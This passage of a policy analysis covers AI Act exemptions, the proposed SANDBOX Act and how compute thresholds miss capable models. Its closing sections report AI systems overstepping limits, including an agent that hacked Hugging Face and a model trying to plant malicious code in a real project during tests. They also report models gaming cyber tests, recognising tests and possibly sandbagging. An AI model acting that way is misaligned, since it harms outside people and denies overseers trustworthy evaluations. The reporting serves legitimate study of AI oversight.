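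The guidelines date from May 2026 and are not binding. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, but does not appear to have adopted one by early December. The Commission can also add or modify grounds through a delegated act.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus came into force on July 27, 2026. It did not change the four grounds or the profiling limit, but it postponed the duties that Article 6(3) provides relief from. The duties for the listed uses now start on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026, so nobody needs the exception yet and there is no record of how providers use it. The duties for AI in regulated products start on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

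The postponement works as a temporary exemption for everyone. The reason is that companies lack the technical standards that would help them comply, not that the systems have become safer. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) records in a later update that the first of these standards appeared only in October 2026.

The delay also benefits older products. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), high-risk systems on the market before the new dates stay outside the Act until their design changes significantly. A company could launch a tool for ranking job applicants in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years without the duties, while a rival that launched an equally risky tool in January 2028 would have to meet all of them. This spares companies the cost of rebuilding existing products, but also gives them a reason not to improve them. Systems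 intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

The Commission had originally proposed to abolish registration for systems exempted under Article 6(3). The final European Union text kept the requirement, justifying it as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but shortened the entry. A provider must still name the ground for its exemption but no longer has to publish a short summary of why that ground applies. Officials can ask for the full assessment, but rivals and job applicants can't look it up and will find it harder to notice a doubtful exemption.

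The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component, one of the criteria for classifying AI built into products as high-risk. Software used only for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The wording therefore exempts exactly the cases that the internal reason for the exemption covers. For example, a program that learns which floor a lift's passengers usually want would be exempt, unless a fault in it could open the doors between floors.

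A medical device or toy that contains high-risk AI may have to satisfy both the AI Act and an older product law. The new Article 2(13) allows particular duties under the AI Act to be limited where the older law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission has until August 2, 2027, to specify in delegated acts which systems and duties qualify and under what conditions.

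The danger is still present in these cases, so the reason for exemption is not strictly internal, but no competing value outweighs safety either. The reason is that the duty would add almost nothing, a ground for exemption that the D.C. Circuit accepted in *Alabama Power*. The Commission has to compare the laws duty by duty. If a toy law required a thorough assessment of hazards but did not mention biased training data, the Commission could relax the AI Act's duty to manage risks but not its duty to check data.

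Legislators gave machinery much broader relief by moving it to a part of the Act's annex covering products to which few of the Act's provisions apply directly. The laws on those products are supposed to adopt corresponding requirements "in due course". If machinery law adopts them late or only in part, the safeguards for machinery will be weaker than Article 2(13) would have allowed.

### Waivers on application

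In September 2025, U.S. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the *SANDBOX Act*, a bill that would let companies apply for temporary relief from federal rules that impede an AI product. The European Union has "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision. It also allows some real-world testing outside these sandboxes. The table compares the U.S. bill with the two European schemes.

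| | SANDBOX Act (proposed) | EU regulatory sandbox | EU real-world testing outside a sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The agency responsible for the rule; the director of a White House office can overrule a refusal | A national authority, or the EU's AI Office for certain systems | The national market surveillance authority |
| Test | Benefits outweigh risks to health and safety, of economic damage and of unfair or deceptive practices | Company and authority agree on a plan with appropriate safeguards | Authority approves a testing plan; participants normally have to consent |
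| How long | Two years, renewable up to four times | A limited period that suits the project, which the authority may extend | Six months, extendable by another six |
| What cannot be waived | Statutes; consumers' existing rights to sue for damages or equitable remedies | Liability for harm to others | The Act's prohibitions; liability for harm to participants |

European sandboxes offer less than a waiver. A company that keeps to its plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the AI Act, but this relief ends with the supervised test that justifies it, and the Act's requirements still apply when the company puts the product on the market. The Omnibus moved the deadline for every member state to have a sandbox from August 2026 to August 2027. It also let the AI Office open a sandbox at EU level, with priority for smaller companies. That sandbox would cover systems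 that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Sandboxes are for AI systems, so joining one does not release a developer from the duties for models with systemic risk.

The SANDBOX Act would let agencies waive a rule for reasons outside the rule's own purpose. Agencies would consider a product's benefits to consumers, the jobs it creates and even the efficiency of the applicant's own business, and could grant a waiver despite a remaining danger. The bill also defines a health and safety risk as one "likely to cause" injury, death or a substantial effect on health. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a catastrophe might not meet that definition, although it is the kind of risk that frontier AI laws are meant to address.

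The bill would let a company seek a waiver from almost any federal agency's rules for any product that contains AI or any production method that uses it "in whole or in part". For example, a meat-packing company that used AI to set the speed of its production line could apply for relief from a workplace safety rule. Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, describes the bill as a way to experiment with policy and as part of a wider movement to remove constraints on AI. The Center for American Progress (2026), in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse for Unfettered Deregulation*, calls it an "unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". The bill's broad definitions give that criticism some support.

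The procedure favours applicants. An agency would have 90 days to decide, extendable once by 30 days, and if it missed the deadline, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would presume that the agency had no objection. An agency that refused would have to explain what harm the waiver could cause, how likely that harm was and why it could not grant part of the request. Under *WAIT Radio*, by contrast, the applicant must make a strong case for a waiver. In Europe too, companies may start real-world tests if the authority has not answered within 30 days, unless national law requires express approval. But those tests last months, while an American waiver could last ten years.

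The director could also propose waivers without a company applying. If an agency refused, the director would write a response to its objections and then decide whether that response was good enough. Having the same official do both removes most of the protection the agency's review was supposed to provide. Renewals would be nearly automatic, since the director would have to grant them unless the facts had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement and failed to fix the breach.

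In other respects the bill has safeguards that the European exceptions lack. Companies would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours and tell customers about the waiver. The director would send Congress an annual report that lists the companies and any harm to the public and includes the application papers. Outsiders could learn much more from this report than from the shortened European register.

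The bill would not exempt anyone from the existing compute thresholds, because those are in state statutes and its waivers cover only federal agencies' rules and guidance. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the threshold in that statute could not be waived either, but a company might obtain a waiver of the Commerce Department's regulations implementing the Act.

Congress had not passed the SANDBOX Act by early December 2026. Legisletter's *S. 2750* lists the bill's latest action as its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Cruz introduced it. Cruz chairs that committee but will lose the chair when the new Congress meets in January, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

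## How far compute thresholds miss their target

Waivers and exemptions are worth the trouble only if the rule they relax gives the wrong result fairly often. A compute threshold does this when it covers a harmless model or misses a dangerous one.

### How many models the thresholds cover

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models above the European threshold of 10^25 operations, and 22 more that it believed were below the threshold but could not rule out being above it. It gives compute figures for 25 of the 33, nine of which are below 2 × 10^25. Only two of the 25, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, are above the American threshold of 10^26, and the figure for Claude Opus 4 is speculative.

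These numbers measure how many models a threshold covers, not how often it errs. Measuring over-inclusion would require knowing which of the 33 models lack the dangers that the law addresses. Candidates include OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, which generate video and so are little help to someone attacking a network or making a toxin. But the EU's code of practice also treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, as Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), and realistic video could contribute to that.

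The original GPT-4 is also on the list. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, reports that by spring 2024 Cohere had released an open model that outperformed GPT-4 with about an eighteenth as many parameters. Extra duties on GPT-4 prevent very little once anyone can download a better model.

The number of covered models is likely to grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many notable models, meaning those that are state of the art, highly cited or otherwise historically important, will exceed a given threshold. It estimates each year's largest training run from spending on chips, computing power per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumes that the compute used for that year's other models is distributed below the largest run in roughly the pattern seen since 2010.

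| Scenario | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | Notable models above 10^26 by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-R1 and the model it was built from as one model, so a law that treated each released version separately would cover more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a 2025 GovAI paper, forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028.

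Few of these models will be near the frontier. In Epoch AI's median scenario, only 11 of the notable models released in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute used by that year's largest model. Maldonado points out that no model on the market had reached 10^26 operations when the Biden administration chose that threshold in 2023.

Whether this growth counts as over-inclusion depends on the law's purpose. The European test compares a model with the most advanced ones, so a model far behind the leaders in 2030 arguably doesn't belong in the stricter class. The American state laws define catastrophic risk by deaths and damage, without reference to other models. If a model trained with 10^26 operations could help someone kill 50 people in 2026, an equally capable one could probably do so in 2030 unless defences had improved. The existence of two hundred such models would be a reason for more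 supervision.

### How capable models stay below the thresholds

Under-inclusion is harder to count because a developer below a threshold usually doesn't have to report anything, but the ways it can happen are fairly well understood.

Developers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that pace, an ability that first required 10^26 operations would require 10^25 after about 3.3 halvings, or 27 months. Across the plausible range, this would take between 17 and 47 months.

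DeepSeek-V4-Pro saves compute by using only a small share of its parameters for each token. Its training took 9.7 × 10^24 operations. If it had used all its parameters, the same training would have taken about 3.2 × 10^26, well above both thresholds. A model that used every parameter would probably have performed better, so the saving for equal performance is less than 33-fold.

Distillation, or training a small model on a larger one's outputs, can save even more compute. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training several small models on about 800,000 examples prepared with the help of DeepSeek's larger models. One of them, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba, then solved 72.6 percent of the problems on a difficult American mathematics exam, compared with 63.6 percent for OpenAI's o1-mini. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and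 error, without a larger model's answers, solved only 47 percent.

Alibaba originally trained the small model on about 18 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.5 × 10^24 operations. If DeepSeek's examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the model went through them twice, the distillation added about 1.5 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of the original training. Generating 800,000 answers of that length with R1 would take only about 3 × 10^20 more. European law counts both amounts, but they would hardly change the total. Even adding R1's own pre-training, about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, would leave the small model below 10^25.

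Reinforcement learning after pre-training can also add a lot of ability with little computation. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. DeepSeek made R1 largely this way from an earlier model, V3, and the score on the same exam rose from 39 to 80 percent. DeepSeek later put the cost of the extra training at $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for V3, so about 5 percent more spending doubled the score. The three state laws and the EU all count this kind of training, but it may add little to a model's total computation. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, were all probably below 10^25 operations.

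Finally, training compute alone can understate what a model can do, because a model can do better by using more compute when it answers, for example by reasoning for longer or making many attempts. *Beyond Training* found in September 2026 that the European threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary approach all ignored this additional compute. Kimi K3 completed its simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If each attempt independently had a one in ten chance, an attacker who made 22 attempts would have about a 90 percent chance of at least one success, without any further training. Ten attempts are too few to establish the rate, however, and real defenders might notice the failures.

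In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity overall had grown 2.6-fold.

Epoch AI reports that the price of running models at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. Part of the fall comes from cheaper chips and better software for running models, so it doesn't show how much less compute is needed to train such a model. Lower prices affect under-inclusion indirectly, by letting an attacker make more attempts for the same money. If the price falls tenfold, ten attempts cost what one used to.

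### Whether a crude filter is good enough

Ball argued in a 2024 essay that compute thresholds appeal to governments because they turn a confusing technology into a number that officials can see. But compute is a poor choice for that number because it is a cost. AI developers already want to use as little of it as they can for a given result, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. Banks, by contrast, generally want to grow even though American law regulates them more strictly as they do.

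Ball thought this left legislators with two bad options. If they kept raising the threshold to match the frontier, it would cover only the largest companies, which already tested their models, while smaller developers soon reached the same abilities with less compute. If they left it at about 10^26, it would eventually cover much of the industry. Ball favored keeping reporting requirements for very large training runs but dropping compute as a trigger for regulating models.

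The forecasts support Ball's worry about a fixed threshold. The claim that the largest companies hardly need regulating looks weaker now, because the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face shows that a company can test its own system extensively and still fail to contain it.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker, who then ran Cohere's research lab, made a broader case the same year in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk keeps changing, so no fixed number can track it. One example was Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed in 2024 with less than a twentieth of the parameters. Llama 3 8B trained on more text, so the gap in compute is smaller, but by the usual formula it still used only about a fifth as many operations. Because the two models are from different years, the comparison shows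 that a threshold goes out of date, but it is weaker evidence on whether compute can pick out the most capable models at any one time.

Defenders of thresholds mostly need only that second claim. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a late 2024 essay on the AI policy news site Transformer, focused on "anticipated" risks, dangerous abilities that models didn't yet have but might soon develop. The most capable language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear there first. Like Heim and Koessler, the essay treated the threshold as a first filter, with any restrictions depending on test results.

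The essay's best argument is that without a threshold, regulators would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, which would hurt start-ups most. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 operations in May 2025, about ten times as many as it had found above 10^25.

Ball and the Transformer essay disagree less than their titles suggest. The essay deliberately leaves aside what to do once a dangerous ability has spread to smaller models, which is the situation that most worried Ball. Pistillo and colleagues also defend thresholds as a practical device but, according to *Beyond Training*, want them combined with capability tests and monitoring after release.

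Later evidence partly supports both. The biggest model is not always the best. Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing when OpenAI released it in February 2025, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and Epoch AI judged the later GPT-4.1 to be better. But in October 2026 Epoch AI reported that models anyone can download were six to seven months behind closed ones at carrying out cyberattacks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about eight months behind in general performance. A threshold that covers the leading closed models could therefore give regulators about half a year's warning before a dangerous ability becomes freely available, possibly in a model below the threshold. Regulators could use that time to prepare defences, but the warning does little to help them control the models that follow.

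### Stopping just short of a line

Ball's argument implies that developers may aim to stay below a threshold. Companies in other fields do this. In France, many labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, examined French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found an unusually large number with just under 50 employees, then a sharp drop in the number of firms at 50. They estimated that the laws' cost to firms was equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour.

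Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, responded to a threshold even more directly. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chips that both exceeded a certain processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as its restricted A100 but fell outside the controls because it exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. A year later the government dropped the data-speed condition, which brought the A800 under the controls, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit below the new limits. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, the controls also provide no way to stop buyers from combining many weaker chips.

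American merger law shows a different effect, in which raising a reporting threshold can weaken enforcement below it. Companies have to report large mergers to the government in advance, and Congress raised the minimum size to $50 million, effective in 2001. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) found that enforcement against the newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors in that range rose sharply. The law still prohibited anticompetitive mergers of any size, but officials no longer heard about the smaller ones in time.

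AI developers have ways to stay below a compute threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes fine-tuning an existing model, reusing parts of one, enlarging a small trained model, and using extra computation when the model answers. The first three reuse computation that somebody has already done, so whether they keep a developer below the threshold depends largely on whether the law counts that earlier computation. Executive Order 14110 did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted toward its threshold.

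Leading developers can hardly use these methods to avoid the European threshold. Grok 4's training run, the largest that Epoch AI knows of, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, fifty times the limit. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations has more reason to use them. It could cut the training data by a tenth, lose very little performance and save money on computation and compliance.

A few models have come close to the threshold of 10^25 operations. Meta reported slightly less than that for Movie Gen, a video model, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training came within 3 percent of it. Neither is good evidence that developers are trying to avoid the law. Budgets and chip supplies limit training runs, and some will end near 10^25 by chance. A developer trying to avoid the law would also be unwise to stop only 3 percent short, because later training counts towards the total.

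The available data could not reveal clustering like that in France even if it existed. The French study had figures for all the country's firms, but Epoch AI lists only a few dozen models near or above the threshold and has to estimate many of them from test scores. Those estimates are off by an average factor of 2.2, so a model trained with 9.5 × 10^24 operations could easily appear anywhere from 4.3 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^25. Developers could also report less compute than they used. An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) urges the EU to build the capacity to check the compute and test results that developers declare. Until it does, regulators can't tell whether a developer that declares a figure below the threshold limited its compute or misreported it.

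### What each remedy would correct

Pangu Ultra and the imagined dangerous model just below the European threshold make a simple test of the possible remedies.

| Remedy | Pangu Ultra | Dangerous model below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold to 10^26 | Released | Still outside |
| Set it at a tenth of the largest known run | Released | Still outside |
| Require a dangerous test result as well ("and") | Released | Still outside |
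| Accept a dangerous test result instead ("or") | Still covered | Covered, if somebody tests it |
| Allow purpose-limited exceptions | Released, if Huawei applies and proves its case | Still outside |
| Let officials add models | Still covered | Covered, if officials find out about it |

Four of the six remedies help only with over-inclusion, and the simplest of these is raising the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. Of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a compute figure, 23 would leave the stricter class, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the merger study suggests that officials would then pay less attention to models between the old and new thresholds, even where other laws applied.

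The Transformer essay proposed that governments test one generation of models and raise the threshold if they find nothing dangerous, which would make raising it safer. Kimi K3's simulated attack suggests that this condition has become harder to meet. By the essay's reasoning, legislators should hesitate to raise the threshold past models that can carry out such an attack.

A threshold set as a fraction of the compute used in the largest training run would adjust without repeated decisions. Grok 4 is the largest known run, and a tenth of its compute is 5 × 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, the largest model at any given time would fall below the threshold about 17 months later, so the number of newly covered models would stay manageable.

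But an indexed threshold would exempt dangerous models as easily as harmless ones. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest model when it was written. If that model was Grok 4, the indexed threshold in 2030 would be 5 × 10^28 operations, and the law would not cover a model trained with 10^28, 20 times as many as Grok 4. To calculate the threshold, developers would also need to know the size of a rival's secret training run. A regulator could solve this problem by publishing the threshold each January for runs that start that year.

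Maldonado wants Congress to ask CAISI, the US government's testing centre, to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. CAISI could build on the capability thresholds already in Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety policies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes reusing these thresholds to decide who may have access to which models. A capability test can correct both kinds of error, but only if it is reliable and somebody runs it on models below the compute threshold. Legislators could require a short set of tests above a lower threshold, such as 10^24 operations, and reserve the full duties for models with worrying results. This would exempt the thousands of smaller models from testing, although distillation means that some of them might be dangerous too.

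A developer that wants an exception will supply its test results. No developer has a similar reason to report that its small model is dangerous, so a power to extend the law to models below the threshold depends on evidence from outsiders, such as academics, rival companies or government testers like CAISI.

The European Commission can designate individual models below its compute threshold, but the 36-person evaluation unit that Stan described can't investigate many models whose developers have told it nothing. California, New York and Illinois gave their agencies no power to designate individual models below 10^26 operations. Adding exceptions to those states' laws would exempt some of the models they shouldn't cover, but it wouldn't bring in any of the models they miss.

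### The unfinished European review

In Europe, the debate over remedies has mostly narrowed to where to set the compute threshold. Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. The Commission planned to brief member states on an update that September and preferred to keep the question out of the wider reform of EU digital law. That reform, the Omnibus of July 2026, left the duties for general-purpose models on their original timetable, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

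Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reported in February that a delegated act revising the threshold was tentatively scheduled for 2026. Bertuzzi noted that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change by April. In September *Beyond Training* still listed 10^25 as the figure in force, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act by early December. If it adopted one now, the European Parliament and the member states would normally have three months to object, so the new figure would probably not apply before March 2027.

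The French and German argument for a higher threshold is about the burden on local companies, which isn't evidence of whether their models are dangerous. A higher threshold would also benefit very few of those companies. Mistral, a French company, is the only developer from an EU country on Epoch AI's list, which estimates training compute at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large 2. Raising the threshold to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP would put both models below it.

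The Act also tells the Commission to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware when it revises the threshold. Better hardware lets the leaders train larger models, which leaves a model at 10^25 further behind and supports raising the threshold. But better algorithms make a model at 10^25 more capable than it would have been in 2023, which supports keeping the threshold or lowering it. The Commission has to decide whether a model's distance from the leaders matters more than its capabilities.

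A higher threshold would also make the power to designate models individually more important, since more models would fall below it. If the Commission raises the threshold before returning to the designation criteria it set aside in early 2026, it will correct over-inclusion without having a clearer way to choose which models below the threshold to add.

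## Whether exceptions stay narrow in practice

Unlike a higher threshold, an exception depends on officials judging each case well. Opponents predict that officials will gradually grant exceptions to applicants with no good claim. Records of American exemptions for small oil refineries and for importers are extensive enough to test that prediction.

### Small refineries

The Renewable Fuel Standard, which Congress created in 2005, requires refiners to blend fuels such as ethanol into petrol and diesel or to buy credits from companies that do. Until 2011, the law exempted small refineries, defined as those that process no more than 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day. After that, a small refinery could ask the EPA to extend its exemption "for the reason of disproportionate economic hardship". The statute doesn't define that phrase. Because the size limit applies to the refinery and not its owner,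 many of the eligible plants belong to large multinational companies.

Hardship is an external reason, since biofuel sales fall just as much when the EPA exempts a struggling refinery as when it exempts a prosperous one. The programme shows how well officials keep to a stated ground, but because that ground is external, the programme is not a direct test of purpose-limited exceptions.

EPA's *August 31, 2026 Decisions on Petitions for RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026) recounts how the meaning of hardship changed. In 2009 the Department of Energy found that no small refinery would suffer hardship, because all of them could buy credits in a competitive market. Congress told the department to look again and to consult the refineries. In its second study, in 2011, the department assumed that buying credits could cost more than blending. It scored each refinery on whether complying burdened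 it more than its competitors and whether complying threatened its survival. Fourteen refineries scored high enough on both. Including later applicants, the EPA exempted 24 refineries for 2011 and 23 for 2012.

In December 2015 Congress told the Energy Department to recommend half an exemption when either score was high enough. Under the first Trump administration the EPA gave those refineries a full exemption. Under President Biden it concluded that no small refinery suffered hardship, because refiners recover the cost of credits by charging more for fuel. It refused every petition it decided in 2022 and 2023. In August 2025 it returned to the Energy Department's scores, this time granting many partial exemptions.

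| EPA decisions | Petitions | Full exemption | Partial exemption | Refused or ineligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April and June 2022 | 105 | 0 | 0 | 105 |
| July 2023 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| August 2025 | 175 | 63 | 77 | 35 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| August 3, 2026 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| August 31, 2026 | 34 | 18 | 11 | 5 |

The EPA went from refusing all 131 petitions for small refinery exemptions to granting at least partial relief on 186 of 231, or about 80 percent. Some refineries got opposite answers to the same petition, because the later decisions included petitions that courts had sent back. The August 2025 figures come from Oklahoma Farm Report's *EPA Announces Action on Small Refinery Exemptions*, and those for November 2025 and August 3, 2026, come from the agency's decisions in EPA (2025) and EPA (2026).

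Judges contributed to the swings. In 2015 the D.C. Circuit allowed the EPA broad discretion over which economic factors to consider. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that a refinery could apply even if its earlier exemption had lapsed, so more refineries could apply. Then, in *Sinclair Wyoming Refining v. EPA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit overturned the 2022 refusals. It held that the EPA had considered only the cost of compliance, although the statute also required it to consider other economic factors. The court also held that the biofuel duty did not have to be the sole cause of a refinery's hardship, and found that the evidence did not show that each refinery had recovered its costs. Unlike the FAA, which had been able to refuse every pilot who asked to fly past sixty, the EPA could not refuse every refinery on a general theory about fuel prices.

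The EPA still believes that refiners usually recover these costs, but concedes that it lacks the detailed local price data needed to check any particular refinery. It is granting exemptions using the Energy Department's score for threats to survival, which assumes that refineries recover nothing. The EPA acknowledges that this assumption probably overstates their costs, and therefore their hardship.

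The fixed conditions gave officials much less trouble. On August 31, 2026, the EPA ruled two refineries ineligible. One had processed more than 75,000 barrels a day in 2025, and the other had never sent a letter that the programme required at the start. The D.C. Circuit had upheld the letter requirement in the same judgment that overturned the refusals.

### Tariffs and political donations

In July 2018 the Trump administration began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods and let importers apply to have individual products excluded. The Office of the US Trade Representative alone decided the applications. An exclusion was more likely if the tariff would seriously harm American interests, if nobody outside China could supply a substitute, or if the product was not strategically important to China. The last ground is close to an internal reason, because the tariffs were a response to Chinese industrial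 and technology policy.

Companies filed 52,747 applications for tariff exemptions. In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied those from publicly traded companies. Officials approved 1,022 of these and rejected 5,993, an approval rate of 14.6 percent. The researchers estimated how a company's chance of approval changed with its lobbying and with donations from its political action committee, a fund that collects money from employees and gives it to candidates, after accounting for the official criteria.

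Applications that met the criteria were more likely to be approved, so the process was not purely political. But a one-standard-deviation increase in donations to Republicans, scaled by the company's size, raised the chance of approval by 3.9 percentage points, from 14.6 to about 18.5 percent for a typical applicant. The same increase in donations to Democrats lowered it by 3.4 points, and more lobbying raised it by 2.2. Fotak and colleagues estimate that, without political connections, officials would have approved about 928 applications instead of 1,022. The difference of 94 is a net figure, so it understates how many decisions politics changed.

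Companies that donate may differ from others in ways that also affect their applications. To reduce this problem, the study used donations from the 2016 election cycle, before anyone knew about the tariffs, and checked that differences between states and industries did not explain the results. The lobbying result was weaker, and was not statistically significant in a version that accounted for the number of employees. Lobbying might also help a company by giving officials useful information, but this doesn't explain the donation result well, since a company that gives to Democrats has no less to tell officials about its imports than one that gives to Republicans.

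One company won exceptions even though the reason for the rule still applied. Meco, a Tennessee maker of grills and furniture, received several exclusions after spending $40,000 on lobbying, although its parts fell under a Chinese industrial programme that the criteria were supposed to protect against. The timing doesn't prove that the lobbying worked. The study's summary for the Cato Institute notes that the findings concern a single administration, but concludes that American institutions do not prevent this kind of favouritism.

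The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended in 2021 that the trade office fully document its procedures for deciding applications. It made a similar complaint about the refinery exemptions in a 2022 report that called for better decision-making.

### An exclusion process that kept to its criteria

A few months before the China tariffs, the same administration put tariffs on steel and aluminium from many countries and created a separate exclusion process in the Commerce Department. The GAO counted about 106,000 requests by 2020, and officials rejected roughly 19,000 of them as incomplete or mistaken. Fotak and colleagues ran nearly the same analysis on 14,671 of the remaining requests and found that neither donations nor lobbying was related to approval. The stated criteria explained the decisions, especially whether an American producer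 could supply a substitute and how many objections other companies filed.

The grounds for an exclusion were narrow, but officials still approved almost 89 percent of the requests in that sample. The high approval rate is also another possible explanation for the missing political effect, because a friendly official has little to offer when nearly everybody gets an exclusion.

Companies seeking refinery exemptions or China exclusions had to submit evidence, and relief lasted only a year at a time. Both programmes therefore had at least two of the five features that should keep an exception narrow, but those two clearly weren't enough. The refinery programme had no defined ground for an exemption, and officials kept changing which scores earned one. It also keeps the analysis of each refinery confidential. The China process had stated grounds, but meeting one only made approval more likely.

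Decisions in the steel process depended on a more factual question, and American mills that could make a product had an incentive to say so when an importer claimed that nobody could. The Commerce Department's inspector general also monitored the process and warned in October 2019 that unrecorded contacts between officials and interested companies suggested improper influence. Fotak and colleagues had expected this extra openness and oversight to prevent the distortions they found in the China process. Two programmes are too few to separate the effect of oversight from that of the high approval rate.

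An AI regulator could copy the public notice and the objections, but it would have fewer well-informed objectors. A steelmaker knows what its own mill can produce, but a rival AI company can't test an unreleased model. Objections would be more useful if the regulator gave independent researchers access to the model before deciding.

### Proving that a model lacks an ability

Whether a model lacks a dangerous ability is a question of fact, and a much narrower one than hardship, but it is hard to answer because failure on a test proves less than success. A model that breaks into a simulated network has the ability to do so, but one that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have made too few attempts or given it poor instructions.

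At Kimi K3's success rate of one in ten on its simulated attack, a regulator who stopped after ten attempts would have about a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) of seeing only failures, and so could miss the ability. The worked example could tolerate an error rate of 6.5 percent, or 0.65 percent if the harm were ten times as large. Getting below those rates would take 26 and 48 attempts, respectively. If the attack worked only once in a hundred attempts, a regulator who made 26 attempts would still miss the ability 77 percent of the time.

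More attempts don't help if the set-up is too weak. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that standard tests limit how much computation a model may use and that raising the limit changes the measured ability. Better instructions can also improve performance, as can tools such as software that scans a network for weaknesses. A developer seeking an exemption has no incentive to look for the set-up that makes its model most dangerous, so the regulator would have to specify a generous set-up or do the testing itself.

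Further training can also make a test result out of date. In October 2026 AISI examined protein models whose developers had removed hazardous material from the training data. The method effectively limited dangerous abilities, but fine-tuning might undo its effect. If a developer released such a model for download, a regulator might correctly find it harmless, but that finding might not hold for a copy modified a month later.

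Some models may also behave differently when they detect a test. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests cyber abilities under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and some safety filters switched off. In July 2026, models in these tests took unauthorised action on the live internet in 19 cases across 122 attempts at two challenges, according to an AISI count quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. AISI was unsure how far the model had recognised that it was acting against real people.

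When AISI replayed the scenario for an October 2026 analysis, newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output more often contained statements that the situation was a test. The drop in attacks may reflect better behaviour or just better recognition of tests. The replay measured what models choose to do rather than what they can do, but a model that recognises a test of its abilities could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In its assessment of the incident, Anthropic discussed how hard it is to build tests that predict real-world behaviour. More realistic tests would be harder to recognise, but the July incident shows that they can put outsiders at risk.

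A high score can also be misleading. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. A model that finds the answer in a badly protected file will look more capable than it is, and its developer could be refused an exemption it deserved. Testers therefore have to check the records of what a model did as well as its score.

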